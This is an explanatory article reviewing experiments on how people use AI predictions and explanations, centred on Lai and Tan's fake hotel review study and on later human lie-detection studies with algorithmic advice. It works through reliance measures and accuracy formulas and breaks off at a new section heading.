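# How people use model predictions and explanations when they decide with AI help

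## What these experiments measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model proposes an answer to a case and a person makes the final decision. Employers, judges and doctors already use such systems, and policymakers often count on the person to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have tried to help people tell bad answers from good ones by providing explanations. An explanation here is any information meant to account for the model's answer, such as highlighted words, a coloured image, a similar past case or a paragraph of reasoning.

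To find out whether explanations help people decide, researchers show them a model's prediction, an explanation of it, or both, and record their decisions. A common summary of the results is that people follow the prediction and ignore the explanation. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) only partly supports this summary. In its experiment on fake hotel reviews, predictions improved people's accuracy far more than explanations alone did, but adding explanations to the predictions improved it further. The summary is also harder to check than it sounds, because "follow" and "ignore" each cover several behaviours, and many experiments can detect only some of them.

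### A typical trial

A small pilot on loan decisions shows the usual format. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) recruited 121 people online and did not require lending expertise. On each trial, a participant saw six facts about a loan application, such as the borrower's monthly income, credit score and interest rate, alongside a model's recommendation to lend or not. The participant then decided whether to lend. One group saw the recommendation with no explanation. Another also saw scores for how much each fact influenced the recommendation, and a third saw the financial return the model predicted from lending and from refusing.

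All participants judged the same 12 applications, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on four. Before that, participants saw three practice cases with the correct answers revealed. The model got one of these wrong, so participants knew it could make mistakes. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so a reliable difference between the groups' decisions must come from the explanations.

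In a one-step design, the advice is on the screen from the start. In a two-step design, the person answers alone, then sees the advice, then may revise. This lets the researcher see how the answer changes. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many workplaces never collect an independent human answer first, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs on predictions of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy, though a later reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, gives some reason to revisit that result.

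*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure whether people rely on advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterward. The proportion across all experiments is probably lower, because several popular measures of appropriate reliance need a first answer. Novices were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies.

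### Kinds of explanation

The easiest explanation to understand comes from a linear text classifier. It stores a weight for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a review, it multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs and adds up the products. It predicts "deceptive" if the total is above zero and "genuine" if it is below. Suppose the weights are +0.8 for "my", +0.5 for "husband", −0.6 for "bathroom" and −0.3 for "small", and a review contains each word once. The total is +0.4, so the prediction is "deceptive".

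The four products are a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. To show it to a person, the designer highlights the words with the largest scores, perhaps using darker shades for larger scores. This usually loses some information. If the shading reflects only size, "bathroom" looks nearly as important as "my", and the screen doesn't show that "bathroom" counted against the prediction. Lai and Tan left out the signs on purpose, because in some of their conditions the highlights would otherwise have revealed the answer.

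In a linear model the contributions add up exactly to the score. A neural network offers no such sum to read off, so other methods approximate one:

- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with words deleted, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model that holds only near that one case.
- SHAP credits each feature with its average effect on the output over the different orders in which one could add the features. The method borrows the idea from game theory, where it serves to divide a payout among players.
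- A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, often by measuring how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly.

Example-based explanations show the person training cases that resemble the current one, sometimes one from each class. A written rationale is text that argues for the prediction, usually written today by a language model. The text may not describe the computation behind the prediction, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely.

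The importance scores in the loan pilot could not help anyone spot which recommendations were wrong, because they were global. They described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant. More generally, Guo and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner who saw the case and the prediction, and knew how both relate to the truth, would gain nothing from an explanation derived from them. If explanations help, they do so by making that information easier for ordinary people to use.

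### Following, trusting and relying

The following rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer equals the model's. Lai and Tan call this "trust", as do other papers, which causes a lot of confusion because people also report their trust on questionnaires. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski and colleagues argue for distinguishing trust, an attitude that scales and interviews can capture, from reliance, a behaviour that researchers have to observe. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), researchers most often use self-reports.

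People's stated willingness to rely on a system only loosely predicts how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people, and at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations, which accounts for about 7%. Questionnaire answers are therefore weak evidence of how people used explanations.

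Measures of behaviour also need to separate following correct advice from following wrong advice. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) recounts that earlier research often aimed simply to get people to follow advice more. That goal makes sense only if the advice is good. Let c be the rate at which people follow correct advice and w the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, so w measures it. Under-reliance is rejecting the model when it is right, which happens at the rate 1 − c. Discrimination is the gap c − w. A person who follows 80% of both correct and wrong advice has a high following rate but no discrimination.

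In a one-step design, participants can appear to discriminate between correct and wrong advice without weighing it. Suppose a participant never looks at the prediction and gets 70% of two-way cases right, with errors unrelated to the model's. Her answers will match correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, so she will appear to discriminate by 40 points. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose argument Raees and Papangelis relay, object to the older measures because they cannot separate judging the advice from happening to agree with it. A control group that gets no advice helps, since it shows what people would have answered without it.

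A two-step design deals with the overlap more directly by counting only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when one of the two is correct. A person who was right can keep or abandon her answer, and a person who was wrong can switch to the correct advice or stay with her answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), turn these outcomes into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. Both ratios exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because in those cases it is impossible to tell whether the advice had any effect.

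What counts as over-reliance depends on the measure. Suppose someone's first answer is wrong, the AI recommends the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. The older definition counts this as over-reliance, but the newer one excludes it because she had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Two papers that report "over-reliance" may therefore count different events, so comparing their figures requires checking the denominators.

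Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The clearest sign is that a person gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can estimate how strongly the advice influences it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fitted experts' final estimates in a pathology task to their own earlier estimates and the model's, and found weights of 0.55 for their own and 0.44 for the model's. The advice influenced experts whether it would have made their estimates better or worse. Raw agreement with the model is a cruder measure of the same influence. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues use it in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), but add that it works only on tasks where the person has a reason to answer differently from the model.

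### From following rates to accuracy

For a choice between two answers, accuracy follows from three numbers. Let p be the model's accuracy. On a random case the model is right with probability p, and the person ends up right by following it, which happens at the rate c. With probability 1 − p the model is wrong. The person then ends up right by rejecting the advice, at the rate 1 − w, because rejecting one of two answers means giving the other. Adding the two routes gives:

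accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

With three or more options the formula gives only an upper limit, since someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. Here is what it yields for a model that is right 80% of the time:

| c | w | Following rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 72% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 88% | 84% |

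Let c be how often a person follows the model when it is right, and w how often she follows it when it is wrong. Raising both from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts her accuracy from 56% to 68%, although she has learned nothing about when the model errs and is only following a fairly good model more often. If c stays at 0.8 and w falls to 0.4, her accuracy reaches 76%, and she follows the model less often overall. A finding that explanations raised accuracy therefore does not, on its own, show that anyone understood them.

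In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance, which rewards following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score as better detection of errors.

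How often people follow the model's recommendations is also, on its own, a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues describe ten cases in which the model is right on seven and the person follows it on seven. If the person follows only the seven correct recommendations, their accuracy is 100%. If they reject three correct recommendations and accept all three wrong ones, it is 40%.

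The last two rows of the table bear on complementary performance, where the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Without discrimination, the pair can at best equal the model's accuracy, and only if the person always follows its advice. To beat the model, the person must fix more errors than she introduces, so (1 − p)(1 − w) must exceed p(1 − c). This gets harder as the model becomes more accurate. When p = 0.8, she must reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice, and when p = 0.95, more than 19 times as often.

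The formula also shows how a person can seem to rely on a model both too much and too little. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Suppose p = 0.8, c = 0.9 and w = 0.8. In 100 cases the person makes 24 errors, 16 of them by accepting wrong advice, so over-reliance looks like the main problem. But following the model every time would have reduced the errors to 20, which suggests the person relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition invites this contradiction because it doesn't separate how often people follow the model from how well they choose when to follow it.

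Their remedy is to calculate two best possible scores. The first is for someone who chooses, case by case, between the person's own answer and the model's. The second is for someone who chooses the same way but must follow the model exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two is the loss from following the model too often or too rarely. Any further loss, down to the person's actual score, comes from following it in the wrong cases. When they applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with law-school admission questions, nearly all the loss came from following the model in the wrong cases. People did follow the model more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores only slightly.

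### What "ignoring" an explanation can mean

A person may never look at the explanation, and researchers can establish this only by measuring attention. They can track people's eyes, or hide the explanation behind a button and log who clicks. They can't tell from final decisions, because someone who reads every highlighted word may still make the same decision she would have made without the highlighting.

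People can also ignore an explanation by looking at it and then deciding as they would have without it. To test for this, researchers show everyone the prediction, give a random half the explanation as well, and compare the two groups. They also need evidence that people looked at the explanation, because finding no difference could also mean that nobody did. And they have to measure separately how often people follow the model when it is right (c) and when it is wrong (w). If the model is 80% accurate, an explanation that raises c by 5 percentage points and lowers w by 20 leaves the overall following rate unchanged but raises the accuracy of people's decisions by 8 points. Researchers who checked only the following rate would wrongly conclude that the explanation had no effect.

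An explanation can also sway people by its presence, regardless of its content. A heatmap, for example, may make a model look competent whichever words it highlights. An experiment that only compares real explanations with none cannot separate this effect from the effect of the content. The researcher has to change the content while keeping the prediction fixed, for instance by highlighting random words, as Lai and Tan did in one condition. If random highlights shift decisions as much as real ones, people responded to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. If real highlights shift decisions more, the content had some effect, though it may only have made people more willing to agree. Whether it helped them judge the advice depends, again, on how c and w changed.

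## Detecting fake hotel reviews with a model's help

In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, participants read a hotel review and decided whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. The experiment is useful for testing the claim that people ignore explanations, because participants saw the model's predictions and explanations both separately and together, and because people are very bad at this task without the model.

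Ott and colleagues assembled the 1,600 reviews, which cover 20 Chicago hotels, for studies published in 2011 and 2013. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the other half about imagined stays. Researchers therefore know whether each review is genuine, which they rarely know about suspicious reviews posted online. But the dataset is artificial. Lai and Tan point out that a real cheat could copy a genuine review word for word, and then nothing in the text would show that it was fake.

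The model was a linear text classifier. Lai and Tan trained it on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the other 320, where it was right 87% of the time. They then hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge the same 320 reviews. Each worker did three practice reviews with the answers revealed, passed an attention check and judged 20 reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, so every review received five judgments per condition.

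Workers earned a dollar plus two cents for each correct answer. Guessing would get about 10 answers right and always copying the model about 17, so copying would earn roughly 15 cents more. This gave workers little financial reason to think hard about the advice or the explanation.

### From no help to a stated accuracy

The control group saw only the review. Three groups saw an explanation but no prediction:

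- **Highlight:** the ten words with the largest weights, all in one colour.
- **Heatmap:** the same ten words in shades of blue, darker for larger weights.
- **Examples:** two labelled reviews from the training data, namely the genuine one and the deceptive one most similar to the review in question.

Five other groups saw the model's prediction. One group saw it alone, and the other four saw it with the examples, the heatmap, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. No group saw both an explanation and the accuracy figure.

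| Shown with the review | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 51.1% |
| Examples | 54.4% |
| Highlight | 55.9% |
| Heatmap | 57.6% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction + random heatmap | 69.3% |
| Prediction + examples | 69.7% |
| Prediction + heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction + stated accuracy | 74.6% |

Explanations without predictions helped only slightly. Workers who saw the heatmap were 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group, and those who saw plain highlights were 4.8 points more accurate. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Workers who saw examples were 3.3 points more accurate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056). They also took the longest of any group, averaging 14.4 minutes, compared with 8.3 for workers who saw the prediction and its stated accuracy. They probably read the extra reviews but learned little from them.

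Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gains from highlighting depended on the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times. One worker said they "tried to match the pattern from the example" by treating reviews full of "my" and "I" as fake. Without that example, the worker could have seen from the blue highlighting that "my" mattered, but not whether it was a sign of a fake or a genuine review.

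The prediction alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points over the control, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 10.6. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore explanations. But workers can also become more accurate just by copying the model's predictions, so we also need to look at when they followed the model.

### Where the heatmap's gain came from

Lai and Tan reported that workers followed the prediction 78.7% of the time when they saw it with the heatmap and 64.4% of the time when they saw it alone. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, reports that workers with the heatmap followed 79.4% of correct predictions and 74.1% of wrong ones.

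Putting these rates into the accuracy formula from the previous section gives 0.87 × 0.794 + 0.13 × 0.259, or 72.4%, which matches the reported 72.5% apart from rounding. If workers had followed 78.7% of the advice regardless of whether it was correct, their accuracy would have been 0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213, or 71.2%. Their ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones therefore added only a little over one percentage point.

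The same calculation works for every group that saw a prediction. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and does not appear in Lai and Tan's results.

| Shown with the prediction | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Following rate | Accuracy | Accuracy if following were blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 65.1% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
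| Random heatmap | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Examples | 75.5% | 69.8% | 74.8% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| Heatmap | 79.4% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| Stated accuracy | 81.1% | 69.8% | 79.6% | 74.6% | 71.9% |

Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised actual accuracy by 10.6 points and the blind-following figure by 10.5, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from workers agreeing with the model more often. Discrimination rose only from 5.1 points to 5.3.

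These gaps are imprecise because the model was wrong on about 42 of the 320 reviews, which leaves roughly 210 judgments made with wrong advice in each condition. Even if every judgment were independent, each figure in the wrong-advice column would be uncertain by about six points either way. A modest change in discrimination could easily have gone unnoticed.

Lai and Tan read the results somewhat more hopefully. They concluded that people can "somewhat" tell correct advice from wrong advice, because workers in all five groups followed correct advice more often. But the difference was statistically significant in only two groups, the one with the stated accuracy and the one with the random heatmap, and not in the group with the real heatmap.

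Two later reanalyses seem to disagree about whether explanations helped on this kind of task, but they measured different things. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a hotel-review experiment and found that all three explanations it examined reliably improved people's decisions. It defined an explanation's value as the difference in accuracy with and without it, so an explanation that merely gets people to copy a good model counts as valuable.

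*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separated discrimination from the general willingness to take advice. In Lai and Tan's data, they found workers lacking in both. Across the four datasets that included explanations, they found no clear pattern of explanations improving either.

Workers' reluctance to take the model's advice deserves more attention than it usually gets. In 100 reviews with the prediction and heatmap, they made about 18 errors by rejecting correct advice and about 10 by accepting wrong advice. Always following the model would have produced 13 errors in total, so a worker who wanted the highest score on this task should have done that.

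That also limits what the experiment can show about catching a model's mistakes, because the workers had so little knowledge of their own to draw on. Berger and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested a different arrangement, in which a person and the model answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. This arrangement did better than what they classed as explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It lost three, all on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the second person is barely more accurate than chance.

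### Random highlights and false accuracy figures

Workers followed the model more often when its predictions came with a heatmap, even if the highlighted words were chosen at random. Lai and Tan gave one group the real predictions with a heatmap that coloured as many words as the real one, but at random. These workers followed the model 73.4% of the time, 9 points more than workers who saw the prediction alone. The real heatmap raised the rate by 14.3 points, so random highlights produced nearly two-thirds of the effect.

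The remaining 5.3 points are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan take them as evidence that workers found useful information in the highlighted words, beyond a placebo effect. The content of the highlights clearly had some influence, but workers who saw real highlights followed correct advice 4.9 points more often than those who saw random ones, and wrong advice 8.2 points more often. The 8.2-point figure is uncertain because there were few wrong predictions, but there is no evidence here that real highlights helped workers catch errors. More likely, sensible-looking highlights made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

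Lai and Tan then showed new groups the same predictions but falsely stated the model's accuracy as 70%, 60% or 50% instead of 87%.

| Accuracy claimed on the screen | Following rate | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 60%, also put as a frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
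| 50%, also put as "5 out of 10" | 66.8% | 65.1% |

Workers who were told the model was right 50% of the time had no reason to give its advice any weight if they believed the claim, since guessing between two answers is just as accurate. They still followed the advice 74.5% of the time, about 10 points more than workers who were told nothing about accuracy. This mistake improved their scores because the model was actually right 87% of the time.

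When the screen added that 50% meant the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", the rate at which people followed the model fell to 66.8%, which was not measurably different from the rate with no figure. Lai and Tan connect this to earlier research showing that people, including doctors, understand frequencies better than percentages. Adding a frequency to the 60% claim lowered the rate by only 2.6 points and left it well above the rate with no figure.

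A random heatmap and a claim of coin-toss accuracy raised the rate at which workers followed the model's predictions by almost the same amount. The two have nothing in common except that each adds detail next to the prediction. Many workers seem to have treated any extra detail as a sign that the model was worth listening to.

### What the heatmap left out

The heatmap improved workers' accuracy when they saw no prediction, and it changed how often they followed the prediction when they saw one. The claim that "people ignore attributions" is therefore false for this experiment if taken literally. The data fit much better with the narrower claim that the heatmap did not help workers tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

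Some of that failure may be due to the design of this particular heatmap. Its shading didn't show which answer each word supported, even when the prediction was visible. A worker who saw "deceptive" and ten blue words could not tell whether nine of them supported that answer or only six. The heatmap also highlighted ten words no matter how far the model's total score was from zero. A linear classifier tends to make more of its mistakes on scores near zero, so the heatmap left out the most obvious clue that a prediction might be wrong.

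Workers also had almost no chance to learn what the highlights meant, because three practice reviews are not enough to learn which of hundreds of words signal deception.

Among workers who saw the prediction and heatmap, those who said in the exit survey that the hints were useful scored 77.6%, and those who said they were not scored 68.9%. This gap is weak evidence that the heatmap helped, because the survey question counted both the highlighted words and the model's prediction as "hints". Workers who said yes may have followed the prediction more, which is enough to raise a score on this task.

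Lai and Tan used a one-step design. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) later used a two-step design for the same deceptive-review task. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) used the reviews to test whether highlights help people understand the model, rather than whether they help people spot fakes. Participants had to guess the model's answer and then edit the review to lower the model's confidence.

### Teaching people the model's patterns first

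If workers did not know what the highlights meant, a short course might help. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this on the same reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* The title refers to one of the model's odder patterns. The word "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" because people inventing a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests are more likely to mention specific places. Few people would work this out from seeing "Chicago" highlighted in blue.

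The study used two kinds of tutorial. The first was a list of six guidelines drawn from research papers. For example, deceptive reviews use more superlatives and more often mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones describe the physical layout more. The second was a set of ten reviews from the training data. Participants judged each review and then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and signed highlights, green for words that suggest "genuine" and red for words that suggest "deceptive".

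The model happened to be right on all ten tutorial reviews, so participants could learn its patterns but never saw one lead to a wrong prediction. This matters if the aim is to help people catch the model's mistakes, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorials failed to establish the right level of trust.

They ran three preregistered experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers split evenly among six groups. Each worker again judged 20 reviews, now for $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer.

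In the first experiment, five groups of workers took a tutorial and a control group did not. All of them then judged the reviews with no help from the model. The control group scored 54.6%, and the trained groups scored between 57.8% and 60.9%. Only the group that read the guidelines and the group that saw ten randomly chosen examples did clearly better than the control group.

Lai and colleagues expected carefully selected examples to teach more than random ones. One algorithm chose reviews that together covered as many of the heavily weighted words as possible. Another repeated important words after a gap, because spaced repetition helps people remember. Neither beat random selection. Although 90% of workers called the combination of guidelines and spaced examples useful, compared with 61% for the random examples, the random group scored higher.

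**Training with live help.** In the second experiment, everyone took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced examples. The groups differed in the help they received while judging the reviews.

| Help during the test | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights + prediction | 72.3% |
| Signed highlights + prediction + guidelines | 70.5% |
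| Signed highlights + prediction + guidelines + stated accuracy | 74.0% |

Unsigned highlights, the kind Lai and Tan used in 2019, did not help trained workers, who scored 57.8% with them. Untrained workers had scored almost the same with the heatmap (57.6%), but in a separate experiment, so the comparison is loose. Colouring the words by whether they pointed to a fake or a genuine review raised accuracy by about 10 points over no help. Adding the prediction, the guidelines or the accuracy figure to the coloured words made no further measurable difference.

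Lai and colleagues see this as good news for human agency, since workers did about as well with signed highlights as they did when shown the model's answer. But workers could have inferred the model's prediction from the colours and followed it, because a review covered in red is one the model probably considers deceptive. Lai and Tan had left out the signs a year earlier for this reason. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much of the gain came from workers weighing the words and how much from counting colours.

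The best score, 74.0%, was also no better than the 74.6% that barely trained workers reached in 2019 when they were shown the model's prediction and an accuracy figure. The top score therefore gives no evidence that the tutorials taught people to correct the model.

Workers who saw predictions followed correct ones significantly more often than wrong ones, which is some evidence that they could tell the two apart. But all of these groups also had the tutorial and signed highlights, so we can't tell which of them, if either, was responsible. Some of the gap might also be coincidental agreement, the usual problem with one-step designs. Trained workers got about 60% right without help, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, coincidence alone could produce a gap of about 20 points.

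Lai and colleagues also counted the workers who beat the model on their own 20 reviews. In the groups that had signed highlights, 26 of 320 did (8.1%), compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. They present this as a hopeful sign that people and models together could outperform models alone. Luck could explain many of these wins. Someone who is right 72% of the time would beat a model that is right 86% of the time in about 9% of 20-review sets, assuming their errors are unrelated. The chance is lower, but not zero, for people who mostly copy the model.

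**Simple and deep models.** The third experiment compared explanations from the linear classifier with those from BERT, a neural network for text that was among the best available at the time. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). Workers saw highlights but no predictions, and half took a tutorial first.

Training improved accuracy for every type of explanation, which is the paper's clearest evidence that tutorials and live highlights work better together. The linear model's highlights helped people more than BERT's, even though BERT was right more often. Workers who had both training and the linear model's highlights reached about 70% accuracy.

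BERT's highlights came from either LIME or attention values, which are numbers inside the network that determine how much it draws on each word. LIME's highlights were signed, so they showed whether a word pointed toward a fake or a genuine review. Attention values are never negative, so highlights based on them could not show this. The attention highlights helped workers least, but the missing signs, rather than the method, could be the reason. Comparing LIME's highlights with the linear classifier's is fairer because both were signed.

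A plausible reason for the linear model's advantage is that workers can apply what they learn from one review to others. "Chicago" has the same weight in every review, so a worker who learns that it suggests deception can look for it in later reviews. LIME calculates new weights for each review, so a word that matters in one may not matter in the next. Lai and colleagues cite their earlier finding that deep models give less consistent explanations than simple ones.

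The result dates from 2020 and concerns highlighted words, so it doesn't show that people learn less from the written explanations that newer models produce. At least one follow-up, *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), used a similar tutorial with live explanations on deceptive hotel reviews and also reported that people improved.

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students do the task while thinking aloud. The students paid attention to the highlights. Of the 12 whose tutorials included example reviews, seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words counted as deceptive or genuine, and they made up reasons to help them remember.

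## When people overrule a lie-detection algorithm

When Lai and Tan's workers saw only a hotel review and the model's prediction, they followed 64% of the predictions. They would have scored better by following more. In other lie-detection experiments, people followed predictions much less often, and in one, seeing the predictions hardly changed how often people agreed with the model. People in these experiments saw predictions without explanations, so the experiments test only the first half of the common summary, that people follow predictions.

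### A prediction that people could move

Kleinberg and Verschuere asked 1,640 people to write about their most important activity outside work in the coming week (*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, 2020; journal version *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, 2021). Some described their own plans, while others were given a stranger's activity and had to pretend it was theirs. The researchers trained a model on four-fifths of the statements to tell the true ones from the false ones, based on how often each used words from 93 categories. The model was right on 69% of the remaining statements.

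They then paid 586 people to judge five statements each, with a bonus of 25p for every correct answer. Judges answered on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started at 50 for one group and at the model's estimate for the other two. One of those two groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by at most 10 points.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies detected | True statements recognised |
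|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Judges free to overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

Judges who could overrule the model did no better than judges who never saw its estimate. Their answers agreed with the model's on 46.8% of statements, compared with 47.1% for judges working alone. In the published counts, judges who could overrule the model agreed with it about as often when it was right (47%) as when it was wrong (46%). Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged about three judges' ratings for each statement, so these rates describe groups and could hide a weak influence on individuals.

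The display probably made the model easy to overrule. Judges were told to adjust its estimate, and 180 of the 325 estimates lay between 40 and 60, so a small change was often enough to turn "deceptive" into "truthful".

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice things a word count misses, such as a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, where it doesn't run. They also hoped people would help most when the model was unsure, but on those 180 statements the model was right 62% of the time and the free judges 55%. The judges knew nothing about the writers' lives, so they may have had few details like the Stansted one to catch.

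### When an accusation costs someone money

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), each writer made one true and one false statement about their weekend plans and earned £2 if a judge believed the lie. Each of 2,040 judges read one statement and earned 50p for a correct answer. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation would cost the writer money.

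The model was right 67% of the time. It identified 81% of lies but only 53% of true statements. Judges with access to it learned that it did better than the average person, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that they never saw the 67% figure.

Judges without a model accused 19% of writers of lying and were right 46% of the time. When the researchers showed everyone the model's prediction, accusations rose to 30% and accuracy to 56%. These judges agreed with 87% of predictions that a statement was true but only 40% of predictions that it was a lie. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people follow a model more readily when they don't have to accuse someone to do so.

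That gap exaggerates the difference in influence between the model's "true" and "lie" predictions. Judges without a model already believed 81% of statements, so judges would have agreed with most "true" predictions without seeing them. If judges with the model would otherwise have accused 19% of writers, whatever the prediction, then a "lie" prediction turned about a quarter of would-be believers into accusers, and a "true" prediction turned about a third of would-be accusers into believers. The second figure is rough because there were few would-be accusers, but the two are close enough that the experiment gives little sign that judges especially resisted "lie" predictions.

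Another group could buy the prediction for 5p, and 31% did. Buyers followed 85% of "lie" predictions and 94% of "true" ones. They may have been keener to accuse people anyway, so the researchers ran another group whose judges could ask for the prediction but never received it. Those who asked accused 28% of writers and those who didn't accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. So wanting the prediction explains little of the buyers' behaviour, but paying for it may have made them more committed to using it.

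Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the group who saw the prediction automatically was also a mixture. If 30% of them behaved like buyers and the other 70% ignored the model, the group would have accused about 32% of writers, close to the 30% it actually accused. If so, the group's 57% following rate is an average over two kinds of people, almost none of whom followed the model at that rate.

### Advice before or after the evidence

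*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested whether the order of events matters, using clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging over £13,000. A contestant who steals while the other splits takes everything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but 46% steal.

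Viewers correctly guessed 53.5% of contestants' choices to split or steal. A model using facial expressions, voice, words, age, gender and the size of the prize got 65.6% right. In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated each contestant's chance of stealing. For two groups, the researchers flagged two clips as very likely to be a steal and two as very likely to be a split. Three of the four flags were right, but viewers weren't told how accurate the model was.

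| When viewers saw the flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "split" flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" flag | Correct on "steal" flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (same clips) | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% | 61% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% | 47% |

Flags shown first had a much larger effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits existing beliefs. A viewer who has seen a "steal" flag can watch for signs of greed, while a viewer who has already made up her mind compares the flag with her own opinion. Asked how they had handled flagged clips, 71% of viewers who saw flags first described trusting the model or combining its flag with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw flags afterward.

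Two other explanations fit less well. Viewers in both groups thought the flags were about equally accurate, so the early flags didn't work by seeming more reliable. People also didn't use them to save effort, since both groups spent about the same time on each clip.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think timing could also explain why earlier studies of algorithmic advice disagree. They sorted 13 of these studies and found that advice changed decisions in all nine where it came before people formed a judgment, and in none of the four where it came after. The pattern is suggestive, but the studies differ in many other ways, including who took part and what they were deciding. At least one classification is also debatable. They put Kleinberg and Verschuere in the "after" group, but in that study the preset slider sat below the statement, and judges could look at it first.

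### Do people reject confident accusations?

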